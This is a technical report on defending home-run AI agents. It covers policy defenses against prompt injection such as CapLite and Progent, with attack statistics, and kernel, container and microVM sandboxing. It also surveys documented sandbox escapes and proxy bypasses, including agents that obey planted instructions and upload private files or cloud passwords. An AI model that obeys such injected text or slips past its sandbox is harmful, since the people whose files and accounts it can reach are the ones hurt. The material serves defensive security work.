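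Now suppose the parent asks the agent to send the date to the teacher, whose address is in the newsletter. The planner commits a message with a placeholder for the recipient. The address appears only in a tool result, so the code removes it from the list of candidates, and CapLite asks the parent to confirm it. If a stranger wrote the newsletter, the address given for the teacher could be the stranger's own, and only the parent could notice.

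Xu and colleagues' main test had nobody to answer such questions, so each one counted as a failed task. In an example with a simulated user, one confirmation was enough to finish the task. These questions account for only 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks.

### Why reading also needs a check

CapLite treats a web address as an authority argument even in a tool that only fetches pages, because fetching a page can leak private text. The other systems restrict reading less. An and colleagues argue that visiting a website chosen by the attacker has no real-world impact, and that AgentDojo is too strict in counting such a visit as a successful attack.

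Xu and colleagues tested injections that told the agent to fetch an attacker's address, in some cases with text from the page attached. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 runs without a defense, 69 with IPIGuard, 21 with Progent and none with CaMeL or CapLite. IPIGuard's assumption is poorly suited to an agent on a home computer, which can read text far more sensitive than a web page.

Another attack planted a record that matched the user's description, such as a second file with the name the user had mentioned. It succeeded in 43 of 104 runs with IPIGuard, 32 with Progent, 2 with CaMeL and none with CapLite. The researchers considered letting CapLite accept a record whose name matched the request, but the same attack succeeded in 23 of 103 runs with this rule. They rejected it because a matching name doesn't show who created the file.

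### What each part contributes

Xu and colleagues removed CapLite's parts one at a time on eight models, seven of them small, with 7,432 attacks per version.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.6% | 26.1% | 0 |
| No mediator | 31.2% | 29.6% | 106 |
| Planner may add writes after reading | 27.7% | 27.0% | 53 |
| Model types values instead of choosing them | 23.6% | 24.5% | 0 |
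| No final report | 12.5% | 11.0% | 0 |

On the same eight models, 1,258 attacks succeeded without any defense. CapLite stopped all of them only when it used both the mediator and the fixed list of writes. Removing the mediator let through twice as many attacks as letting the planner add writes, and Xu and colleagues attribute CapLite's security to the mediator. The mediator also lowers benign utility by 5.6 points.

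The 53 attacks in the third row used only values that the parent might well have mentioned. If the request names an account, an injected instruction to pay that account a second time passes the mediator's check on the recipient. Fixing the number of payments in advance prevents this. Choosing values from a list adds no measurable security, because the mediator checks the value anyway, but it helps small models avoid errors.

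### What CapLite leaves open

No attack succeeded in the main test, as expected from the design. If the code works, injected text can't add a write or direct one to a recipient the user never mentioned, whatever the model does. The result is good evidence that the code works, but weaker evidence of protection against harm that doesn't need a new write or a new recipient.

Message text is the largest gap. The model writes it after reading the e-mails, so a hidden instruction could put a phishing link in the homework reminder. It could also get the model to open other e-mails and copy from them into the message. Nothing leaks if the message goes to the parent, but private mail could end up in the whole class's group chat if the parent asked for the message to go there. Dates aren't authority arguments either, so an injection could move the homework to the wrong day.

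False answers also get past some of these defenses. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent recommend a certain hotel. In an example with Gemma-4-12B, the agent repeated the recommendation under Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite, but not under CaMeL, because the model that wrote the answer was never given the hotel's reviews.

CapLite also relies on accurate tool names. Its word lists sorted all 74 of AgentDojo's tools correctly, but the developers of those tools had no reason to deceive anyone. A hostile MCP server could offer a tool called "get_weather" that sends data somewhere, and CapLite would treat it as read-only. Legitimate shell tools would be hard to use. "Run" is on neither list, so CapLite would probably reject such a tool, and if it did accept it, the parent would have to type the exact command in the request.

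### The cost in lost tasks and tokens

CapLite's utility under attack averages 29.0%, compared with 50.2% for an undefended agent. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor planning by small models. In 43% of failures on ordinary tasks, the plan contained the wrong writes or left one out. In another 38%, the agent got the task wrong even though nothing blocked it. A plan also can't repeat a step for each item in a list or take different steps depending on an e-mail's contents.

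Model weakness explains only part of the loss. Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks without a defense but 27.8% with CapLite, a worse result than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's. The 9B model is good at using tools, so much of the loss must come from CapLite making it decide on every write before it sees any data. CaMeL's programs can loop and branch. Gemma-4-12B writes them reliably, and with that model CaMeL scored 13.5 points higher than CapLite under attack.

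CapLite uses fewer tokens than having no defense. At 1,000 tokens per second, the laptop would need about 20 seconds of processing per task with CapLite, 26 without a defense and 60 with Progent or CaMeL. These comparisons are rough because output tokens take longer than this and caching saves some time. CapLite saves tokens partly by cutting each tool result to 6,000 characters, which suits a short context but could remove a homework date near the end of a long newsletter.

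### An attacker who targets the policy

Defenses that look for suspicious text have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Clever wording doesn't affect code that compares an address with a list, so an attacker has to target the decisions a model still makes. In Progent, a model still updates the policy. It doesn't see the tool result when it decides whether the policy needs to change, but it reads the result to write the new policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this step still depends on the model ignoring malicious instructions.

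Narisetty and colleagues tried to attack Progent on part of AgentDojo. They used Qwen2.5-7B both to run the agent and to write the policies, and let the harness accept policy updates automatically. Their injection described the harmful action as a routine, already approved step so that the model would add it to the policy.

| | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
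| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defense. They used one handwritten template and only eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one setting, no attack worked even without Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, whose security tools follow the same approach. Still, their 4.2% is close to the 4.3% that Xu and colleagues measured for Progent on Qwen3-8B.

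In this test, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent. On a laptop, that could turn a short wait into several minutes.

Shi and colleagues had tried three adapted attacks of their own with GPT-4o, including an automated one, and found that attack success rose only slightly. Neither study searched for the wording that works best against a particular small model, as PISmith does against other defenses. An attacker with a copy of the laptop's model could do that search, and a policy written by the model would be the obvious target.

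### Jobs that can't be planned in advance

All of Xu and colleagues' results come from AgentDojo, which suits systems that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the agent must follow an instruction on the shop's page to log in first.

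GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defense, 30.0% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Even DRIFT reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The same researcher led the work on DRIFT and on this benchmark, so DRIFT's lead over the other defenses should be treated with some caution. The study did not test CapLite or any small model. CapLite would probably do badly too, because it fixes every write before the agent sees the page.

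Many jobs for a home agent are more predictable than that. For the homework reminder, one handwritten rule about recipients would be enough. Progent supports such rules and doesn't let a model-written policy override them. On a second benchmark, ASB, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero with handwritten rules, compared with 3.9% with policies written by GPT-4o.

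## Isolating the code an agent runs: process limits, containers and virtual machines

The homework reminder runs no code, but many other jobs do. Suppose the parent asks the agent to sort ten years of school documents into folders, and the model writes a short Python script to do it. The permission gate checks only the command that starts Python. Once the parent approves that command, the gate can't stop the script from doing harm, whether because it contains a mistake or because a hostile document influenced the model that wrote it.

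A sandbox limits what the script can do once it is running. If the script can write only to the documents folder and has no network connection, it can't delete the family's photos or upload a tax return, even though the model and the gate were both wrong. The same limits apply to any program the script starts. The script can still do damage inside the documents folder, because the job requires access to it.

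### Where the boundary lies

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies isolation methods by whether the untrusted code shares the machine's kernel, runs inside a language runtime or gets a kernel of its own.

The lightest method gives the kernel a set of rules for one process and everything it starts. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files and network ports the process may use, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the system, which can leave out most of the user's folders. macOS has Seatbelt, which enforces a written profile of permitted actions. According to the *Shell Sandbox* documentation for LocalGPT, a small harness, Apple has deprecated Seatbelt, but it still works, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's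 Gemini CLI use it.

A container combines several of these kernel features with an image, a package of files that includes the tools the code needs. To the code, the container looks like a separate small computer. On Linux, it still shares the laptop's kernel, while on a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, when a user turns sandboxing on, the harness uses a Docker container that by default has no network, a read-only system and no special privileges.

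A bug in a shared kernel can let code escape from a container or get around process rules. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel because agents run arbitrary code by design, and that code can attack a shared kernel directly. A microVM provides a separate kernel by running the code in a small virtual machine. Hostile code would then have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the laptop. The program gVisor handles system calls in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but warns that its protection may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

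WebAssembly moves the boundary into a runtime, a program that executes code compiled to a portable format. The code can't make system calls itself and can use only the functions the runtime provides. IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, runs its tools this way and lets them access only a workspace folder and listed web addresses. Pirch and colleagues point out that this isolation doesn't cover tools called through an MCP server. WebAssembly also suits purpose-built tools better than ordinary shell commands, which aren't compiled for it.

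Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against either, because the ranking depends on the threat. Configuration can matter more than the choice of method. For example, a microVM that shares the whole home folder protects the family's files less than a process rule that allows access to only one folder.

### Windows

Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suited a coding agent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes the options OpenAI rejected:

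- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need, while a coding agent may start almost any program.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's own files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files, but using them would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the machine.

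Wiesen's first prototype ran commands with a restricted token, which makes Windows allow a write only if both the user and an identity that exists only for the sandbox have permission to write to the file. This worked for files and didn't require administrator rights. The network block was much weaker because it only changed settings that programs use to connect, and a program could ignore them and open a connection anyway.

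A firewall rule would have been stronger, but Windows couldn't apply one only to commands that Codex ran as the ordinary user. The current version therefore asks for administrator rights during setup and creates two extra local users. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them, and Codex runs commands as that user when they should have no network access. These commands can still read files almost anywhere, so the design protects private files mainly by keeping the commands offline.

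Other harnesses may not need to build their own isolation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced an early preview of Execution Containers, which apply a developer's rules to an agent. Process isolation limits a command's access to files and the network. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft still planned to add microVMs and Linux containers. It lists OpenClaw as using Execution Containers and Hermes as planning to.

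### How Sandlock works

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents' commands that needs no administrator rights, image or virtual machine. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the program. In Sandlock, the kernel enforces every rule that it can settle in advance, and a supervisor process outside the sandbox makes the other decisions.

The fixed rules cover which folders the script may read or write, which network ports it may use and which system calls it may never make. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the script does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. For the parent's script, the process starts like this:

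1. Sandlock creates a child process that will later become the script.
2. The child process applies the Landlock rules to itself, then a seccomp filter. It can't remove either one afterward.
3. The child waits until the supervisor is ready to receive its requests.
4. It starts Python, and any program that Python starts inherits the rules.

When the script makes a system call that needs a decision, seccomp pauses the script and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can refuse the call, let it continue or carry it out on the script's behalf.

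Part of the script could replace the destination address after the check but before the connection. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address once, checking the copy and using that copy to make the connection itself. Before the supervisor inspects the arguments of a new command, it freezes every process that could change them. If it can't freeze those processes, it refuses the command.

A harness can also tighten the rules during a job. Installing a package requires the network, but testing it afterward may not, so the harness can cut off network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to block it, because hostile code can rename the program. The harness uses the name only to decide when to tighten the rules, and the kernel and the supervisor enforce them.

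Like YoloFS, Sandlock can hold back file changes, but not data sent over the network. The supervisor redirects each write to a separate folder and leaves the original files unchanged. When the script reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. Afterward, the harness can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.

Harness developers can also split a job into stages with different limits. One stage, with no network access, might read a stranger's worksheet and pass the text to a second stage that can use the network but can't open the family's files. CaMeL and similar systems assume a separation like this, and Sandlock can have the kernel enforce it. But the first stage can pass on misleading text, as a reader agent can, and the developer has to divide the job sensibly.

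All ten of Wang and Zheng's checks behaved as intended, including those for blocked reads, writes and connections. The checks show that the rules take effect, but didn't include attempts to break out. Sandlock relies on the kernel having no exploitable bugs. Its memory limit counts what a program requests through certain system calls, which catches accidental overuse but not every deliberate attack. The researchers still recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

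### What isolation costs

Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

| Method | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or firejail | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

The paper describes its own measurements only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are less certain. On a machine with a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command. Docker, this time in its usual setup with administrator rights, took roughly a quarter of a second from start to finish, 44 times as long as Sandlock.

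For 20 commands, start-up takes about a tenth of a second in total with Sandlock and five seconds with a new Docker container for each command. The example laptop would spend about 26 seconds reading prompts for an ordinary AgentDojo task, so even five seconds is tolerable. A harness can also keep a container running between commands, as Hermes does. OpenClaw uses one container per agent by default. Start-up time is therefore a weak reason to avoid containers on a machine where the model is the slowest part.

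Sandlock's basic rules barely slowed a program once it was running. The database program Redis handled 75,200 writes per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its unsandboxed speed, and its slowest 1% of requests took about three times as long.

Calls that go through the supervisor take longer. A short network exchange took 55 microseconds with the supervisor, 20 without it and 19 in Docker. The difference hardly matters when a model takes seconds to reply. Wang and Zheng give no timings for a job that opens thousands of files with provisional changes turned on. Such a job could be slower because the supervisor also handles the file calls.

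They also don't compare memory use, which could matter more on a small machine. On recent Macs, the processor and graphics chip share memory, so memory a virtual machine occupies isn't available for the model or its context.

### Why the model usually stays outside

A sandboxed harness can call a hosted model over an ordinary internet connection. A local model needs the laptop's graphics processor to run at a useful speed, and many sandboxes can't use that processor. A Linux container can use it with extra software. OpenClaw has a setting that gives its containers access to the graphics processor, but the setting requires a compatible system such as NVIDIA's container toolkit.

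Using a graphics processor to run a model is harder in a virtual machine, because code there can use only the devices that the virtualization software provides. Many microVM systems don't provide a suitable graphics processor, and Linux containers on a Mac have the same problem because they run inside a virtual machine. Passing the graphics processor through to the sandbox also exposes its driver, a large and privileged piece of software, to the code inside.

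People therefore usually leave the inference server on the host, outside the sandbox. This is less dangerous than leaving the harness there, because the model's output can't do anything until a harness acts on it. However, the server still processes hostile text without the sandbox's protection. For example, one researcher crashed Ollama with a single message, and that attack would have affected a server on the host.

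Docker (2026) published an arrangement of this kind for OpenClaw in February. The whole harness runs in a microVM and can read and write only the workspace folder the user shares with it. The model runs on the host in Docker Model Runner, Docker's inference server. The example uses a 20-billion-parameter model, but users can choose a smaller one.

Connecting the two takes some extra work. Inside the microVM, "localhost", the address a computer uses for itself, refers to the microVM, so OpenClaw can't find the model there. Docker adds a bridge of about 20 lines of code, and each request follows this path:

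OpenClaw → bridge inside the microVM → Docker's network proxy → Model Runner on the host.

The bridge is needed because OpenClaw's underlying software ignores the usual proxy settings. The user also has to let the proxy contact the host's localhost, which exposes any other programs that accept connections there. For hosted models, the proxy can add the user's API key outside the microVM, so the agent never has the key and can't leak it.

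### The whole harness or only its commands

Nous Research's *Hermes Docker Setup* offers two arrangements. Hermes can run entirely inside a container, or it can run on the host and send only its commands to one. The choice determines what the sandbox protects:

| | Only commands inside | Whole harness inside |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the harness | Can expose anything the user can open | Stays within the sandbox's limits |
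| Plug-ins and local tool servers | Often run outside | Run inside if the harness starts them there |
| Passwords for mail and chat | Can stay out of the commands' reach | Must be inside unless a proxy adds them |
| Files on the laptop | The harness can still reach them | Only shared folders are available |

OpenClaw's built-in sandbox covers commands and file tools but leaves the main process on the host. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) run outside the sandbox, so a sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the file tools from reading it. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

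NVIDIA likewise recommends running the entire tool inside the sandbox, because add-ons that run outside it give an attacker a way around it. This is the better choice for the laptop if the parent installs skills or tool servers. If the agent uses only built-in tools and a few commands, sandboxing only the commands keeps the mail password away from the code most likely to be hostile.

Pirch and colleagues tested five attacks that a sandbox should stop, including overwriting the agent's code and stealing saved credentials. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All five succeeded against OpenClaw in its default configuration, without a sandbox. Nanobot, a minimal harness, resisted all five with its sandbox turned on. One attack succeeded against IronClaw and one against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs all of OpenClaw inside a container. These were direct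 attacks, so an attacker who combined several weaknesses might do better.

All four agents could still send unauthorized messages, because a sandbox that blocks an agent's access to files doesn't stop the agent from misusing an account it needs for its work. Preventing unauthorized messages also requires a rule about who the agent can message.

Some harnesses relax their permission checks when commands run in a sandbox. Nous Research's *Security* explains that Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands that run in a container, because it treats the container as the security boundary. The user's own rules for blocking particular commands still apply. Skipping the checks avoids many unnecessary prompts but removes a layer of protection from any files the user has shared with the container.

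### Why people don't use sandboxes

Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) said they currently used an isolation environment for their agents, 7 said they had stopped using one and 35 said they had never used one.

Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were about setup and connections:

| Difficulty | People who named it |
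|---|---|
| Setting up tools, logins and preferences from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports, localhost or networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation | 5 |
| Slow performance | 4 |

Nine of the 26 current sandbox users reported no significant difficulties. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only 4 had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Making sandboxes easier to use would help people who have tried one, but most of the others wouldn't use one unless it was on by default.

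The 38.2% figure is a rough indication at best. Prasakis found respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and a university course, and a third of the coding-agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects actual use to be much lower. However, seven people who said they had never used a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was enough, so some of them may have been using one without counting it. The survey also didn't focus on people who run local models.

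Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on macOS, to address the main complaints. It shares the current folder automatically, forwards new network ports and lets users paste images into the agent's session. Prasakis compared it with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests, each checking whether a product had a built-in way to do a particular task. A sixth product qualified for the comparison, but Prasakis couldn't get it to work.

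| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel and Docker's product tied for the top score, but this doesn't show that SideKernel is as good. Prasakis developed SideKernel, designed the tests and ran them, and acknowledges the bias. Setting the pass criteria beforehand reduced that bias, but the tests still cover the problems SideKernel was built to solve. All tests also count equally, so pasting an image counts as much as allowing only chosen internet addresses, which SideKernel couldn't do.

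The scoring also has an inconsistency that favors SideKernel's competitors. Three products passed a test that requires transferring a file into the sandbox without typing a command on the host, even though they need such a command. More importantly, a high score is little evidence of security, because no test included an attempt to break out of a sandbox. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

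### Defaults, and what happens when a sandbox can't start

Most general-purpose harnesses that people run at home still leave sandboxing to the user. The table describes the ordinary local installation, based on documentation from March to November 2026.

| Harness | Sandbox on by default | If the sandbox isn't available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No | Commands fail if the default container image is missing |
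| Hermes | No | The user has to choose another place to run commands |
| Claude Code | No | Commands run without it unless the user forbids this |
| Codex | Yes | Shows a warning at startup on Linux |
| LocalGPT | Yes | Uses weaker protection and warns the user |

The OpenClaw entry predates version 2.0. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) describes running commands directly on the host as the default and doesn't classify it as a vulnerability. NemoClaw is an exception among OpenClaw-style agents because its design includes a sandbox.

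Even a recent Linux system may block a feature that a sandbox needs. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict user namespaces, which bubblewrap uses to give a program its own view of the system. Anthropic's fix grants an exception to bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine. OpenClaw prefers a narrower exception, which is safer for the laptop, and describes the machine-wide setting as a fallback with security tradeoffs.

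Older kernels have fewer of the features that process rules depend on. Sandlock does not run on Linux versions before 6.12, to avoid silently applying weaker rules. LocalGPT uses whichever features are available. Without Landlock, it can still block the network but does not restrict a command's access to files at the kernel level, and it shows a warning. If none of the features are available, it applies only resource and time limits, and the user must explicitly accept this.

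Refusing to run is safer for an agent that works overnight, since nobody will see a warning. Claude Code's failIfUnavailable setting makes it exit at startup if the sandbox can't start. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so users who want one have to run it in WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows.

That setting doesn't cover commands that fail inside a working sandbox. Claude Code may retry such a command outside the sandbox, and if a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. So a user who has allowed every Python command has also allowed Python to run outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off these retries.

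Users can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a harmless file in a folder that should be off limits. The agent has to create the file itself, because a command the user types may run outside the sandbox. LocalGPT has a single built-in command that tests blocked files, network access and time limits.

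## Openings around the sandbox: shared files, network access and local servers

A sandbox can pass that test and still let an attack through, because the code inside has to exchange data with the laptop. The script that sorts the school documents needs the documents folder, a script that downloads a timetable needs the network, and a harness in a container needs the model on the host. The sandbox limits which of these connections exist, but it can't check whether the data passing through them is safe.

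### Files that other programs trust

When sandboxed code writes to a shared folder, programs outside the sandbox may later open the files with all of the user's rights. Most programs only display the files, but some treat certain files as instructions, so sandboxed code can cause a command to run outside the sandbox without breaking any rule.

Pillar Security found this pattern in several coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways past the sandboxes and command checks of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These products normally use hosted models, but the weaknesses do not depend on where the model runs. Like the example laptop's agent, each product has a harness on the user's computer that starts commands in a sandbox and shares a working folder with them.

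| Product | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension outside the sandbox ran a program the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | A Git extension acted on settings in a folder the sandbox rules didn't recognize | Fixed |
| Cursor | Cursor ran hooks from the project folder outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The host later ran a task file the agent had written | Google lowered its priority |
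| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed every system feature that its rules didn't name | Google lowered its priority |
| Codex CLI | An allowlist trusted a Git command by its name, whatever its arguments | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker's background service | Fixed |

The first four cases involve a file that the agent was allowed to write. Programming tools have long used settings in the project folder to decide what to run, on the assumption that a person wrote those settings. The Python extension, for instance, ran the project's own copy of Python while looking for one to use. An agent that has obeyed a hostile e-mail can now write the same settings.

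An agent that can reach Docker's service doesn't need high privileges itself, because the service runs with them, starts containers on request and can give those containers access to the host's folders. OpenClaw's sandbox is a Docker container, so the harness needs access to Docker's service, but the container it starts should not have that access.

Google judged its two Antigravity cases difficult to exploit because the user would have to be tricked or trust a project containing a prompt injection. That is a weak reason to leave such a vulnerability in an agent that runs a small model. Qwen3.5-4B followed about one in five injections on AgentDojo, and a sandbox is meant to protect the user when the model has already followed one.

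Pillar sells software that watches for these handoffs on company computers, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. But the fixes and the bounty confirm that most of the findings were real.

The general fix is to treat a file as a command if it can start a program. The harness either asks the user before the agent creates or changes such a file, or it runs the program that reads the file under the same limits as the agent. Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the project or the agent created each file. Programmers would then see more approval prompts, because projects contain many such files.

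A downloaded project can also come with malicious settings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of Claude Code acting on a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust it. In one, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook that an attacker had put in them. It now waits for the user's answer about whether to trust a project before reading the project's settings.

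A folder of school documents has fewer files of this kind than a programming project, but the harness itself reads some. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md into every session, so a sandboxed script that can write to that file can plant instructions for an agent that also has the mail tool. The parent should therefore keep the harness's memory, skills and settings out of the shared folder.

### Two attacks on Claude Cowork

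Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also uses a hosted model. Its local version runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, a setup someone might also choose for a local model. According to Anthropic, the first version could access only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, and passwords stayed in the host's keychain.

Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because some of them need other programs on the host.

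On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI showed that an agent could escape Claude Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to be able to use. The researchers gained access to that account through a bug in the Linux kernel. The agent could then read and change anything the Mac's user could, including keys to other computers, without triggering an approval prompt.

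The SharedRoot attack worked because the host shared too many files with the virtual machine, and only a rule inside the virtual machine restricted access to them. The attack did not have to break the software that runs the virtual machine. In a safer design, the host shares only the chosen folder, so even an administrator inside the virtual machine cannot open any other files on the host.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs code in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who still run it locally remain exposed unless they make the configuration stricter themselves. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks and noted that SharedRoot works only under several conditions at once, including a vulnerable kernel and local mode.

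The Windows attack instead started on the host. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin ran its own code inside Anthropic's signed program there. A background service trusted that program to control the virtual machine but did not check two of the settings it received, which let Armadin run commands as the virtual machine's administrator and remove its network limits. Armadin reported this on March 20, and Anthropic replied four days later that it didn't qualify as a vulnerability because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

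In its reply, Anthropic assumes that the virtual machine is meant to protect the computer from the agent. For a family laptop, that assumption is right and the Windows attack adds little to the harm, because hostile code already running on the host under the user's account can usually read that user's files without using Cowork.

Armadin is concerned with company networks, where an intruder on an office computer wants to stay hidden. Anthropic confirms that security software on the host can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine, so an intruder who controls that machine and can remove its network limits has a good place to work unseen. The service should have enforced those limits itself under either assumption, because otherwise a bug in the agent's loop on the host could also remove them.

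NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that can be exploited only by code running on the host. Affected versions of Cowork started a virtual machine without verifying the contents of its disk image, so unprivileged code on a Mac could alter the image and stay in the virtual machine after a restart.

SharedRoot began with code inside the virtual machine. A sandbox for agents should contain an attacker who starts there, so Anthropic's argument about Windows doesn't excuse SharedRoot.

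### How an egress proxy works

Cutting off the network prevents leaks but also prevents the agent from downloading anything. simedw (2026), in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes the problem as giving an agent enough internet access to be useful without letting it send secrets to any server it likes. Egress control limits which addresses it may contact, usually through a proxy, a program that makes connections on its behalf:

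1. The sandbox blocks every direct connection to the internet, leaving the proxy as the only way out.
2. When the script wants a web page, it gives the proxy the site's name.
3. The proxy compares the name with an allowlist.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numerical address, connects and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it refuses.

The block in the first step matters most, because hostile code can ignore a proxy setting, as it could in OpenAI's first Windows prototype. The block also has to cover DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses. A DNS lookup eventually reaches a server chosen by the owner of the name, so hostile code can send out stolen text by putting it in the name it looks up. According to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), httpjail, a filter for coding agents, allowed all DNS lookups by default but blocked all other non-web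 traffic. Having the proxy do all the lookups closes this gap.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the name of the site but not which page the script requests or what data it sends. To check more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The sandbox must then trust a certificate that the proxy created, and programs that accept only the site's own certificate stop working. Any passwords in the traffic are also readable inside the proxy.

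### When an allowed address carries data out

Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product needed them. An outside researcher placed a file with hidden instructions in the shared folder, along with an access key for a separate Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list.

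Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a grant of abilities, because allowing an address allows every action available there. To fix this, it added a second proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic and accepts only requests with the session's own token. Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other program.

The laptop would have the same problem with Telegram. Its allowlist has to include Telegram's servers for the homework reminder to work, but hostile code could carry credentials for a stranger's Telegram account and send the family's mail there. A proxy that checks only the address would let this through, but it could block it by also requiring the parent's own token and chat number.

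A list of allowed sites is still much better than none. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions into Claude Code. The prompt contained instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address, and Claude followed them in 24 of 25 attempts. A model's ability to reject instructions in tool results doesn't help here, since these came from the user. Blocking addresses not on the list would have stopped the transfer. People who copy setup prompts from online forums take a similar risk.

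Proxies can have bugs too. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that attackers could get past Claude Code's network allowlist from October 2025 to March 2026, and that Anthropic published no advisory when it fixed the bug. In Anthropic's account of Cowork, the custom proxy also failed, while the established isolation software around it did not. A user who builds a proxy for a home agent would do well to keep it small and use existing software where possible.

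### Keeping passwords out of the sandbox

A proxy can also supply credentials that the agent never sees, as Docker's does for hosted models. The script sends its request with no credential or with a placeholder. The proxy checks the destination, adds the real credential and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. It must also remove the credential from any reply that repeats it.

Hostile code then has no credential to steal, so the attacker can't keep using the account from another computer. But the code can still use the account through the proxy while the job runs. If the proxy adds the parent's mail password to any request the code makes, the code can send any mail the parent could. The proxy therefore needs rules that limit what each credential can be used for, such as reading messages but not sending them.

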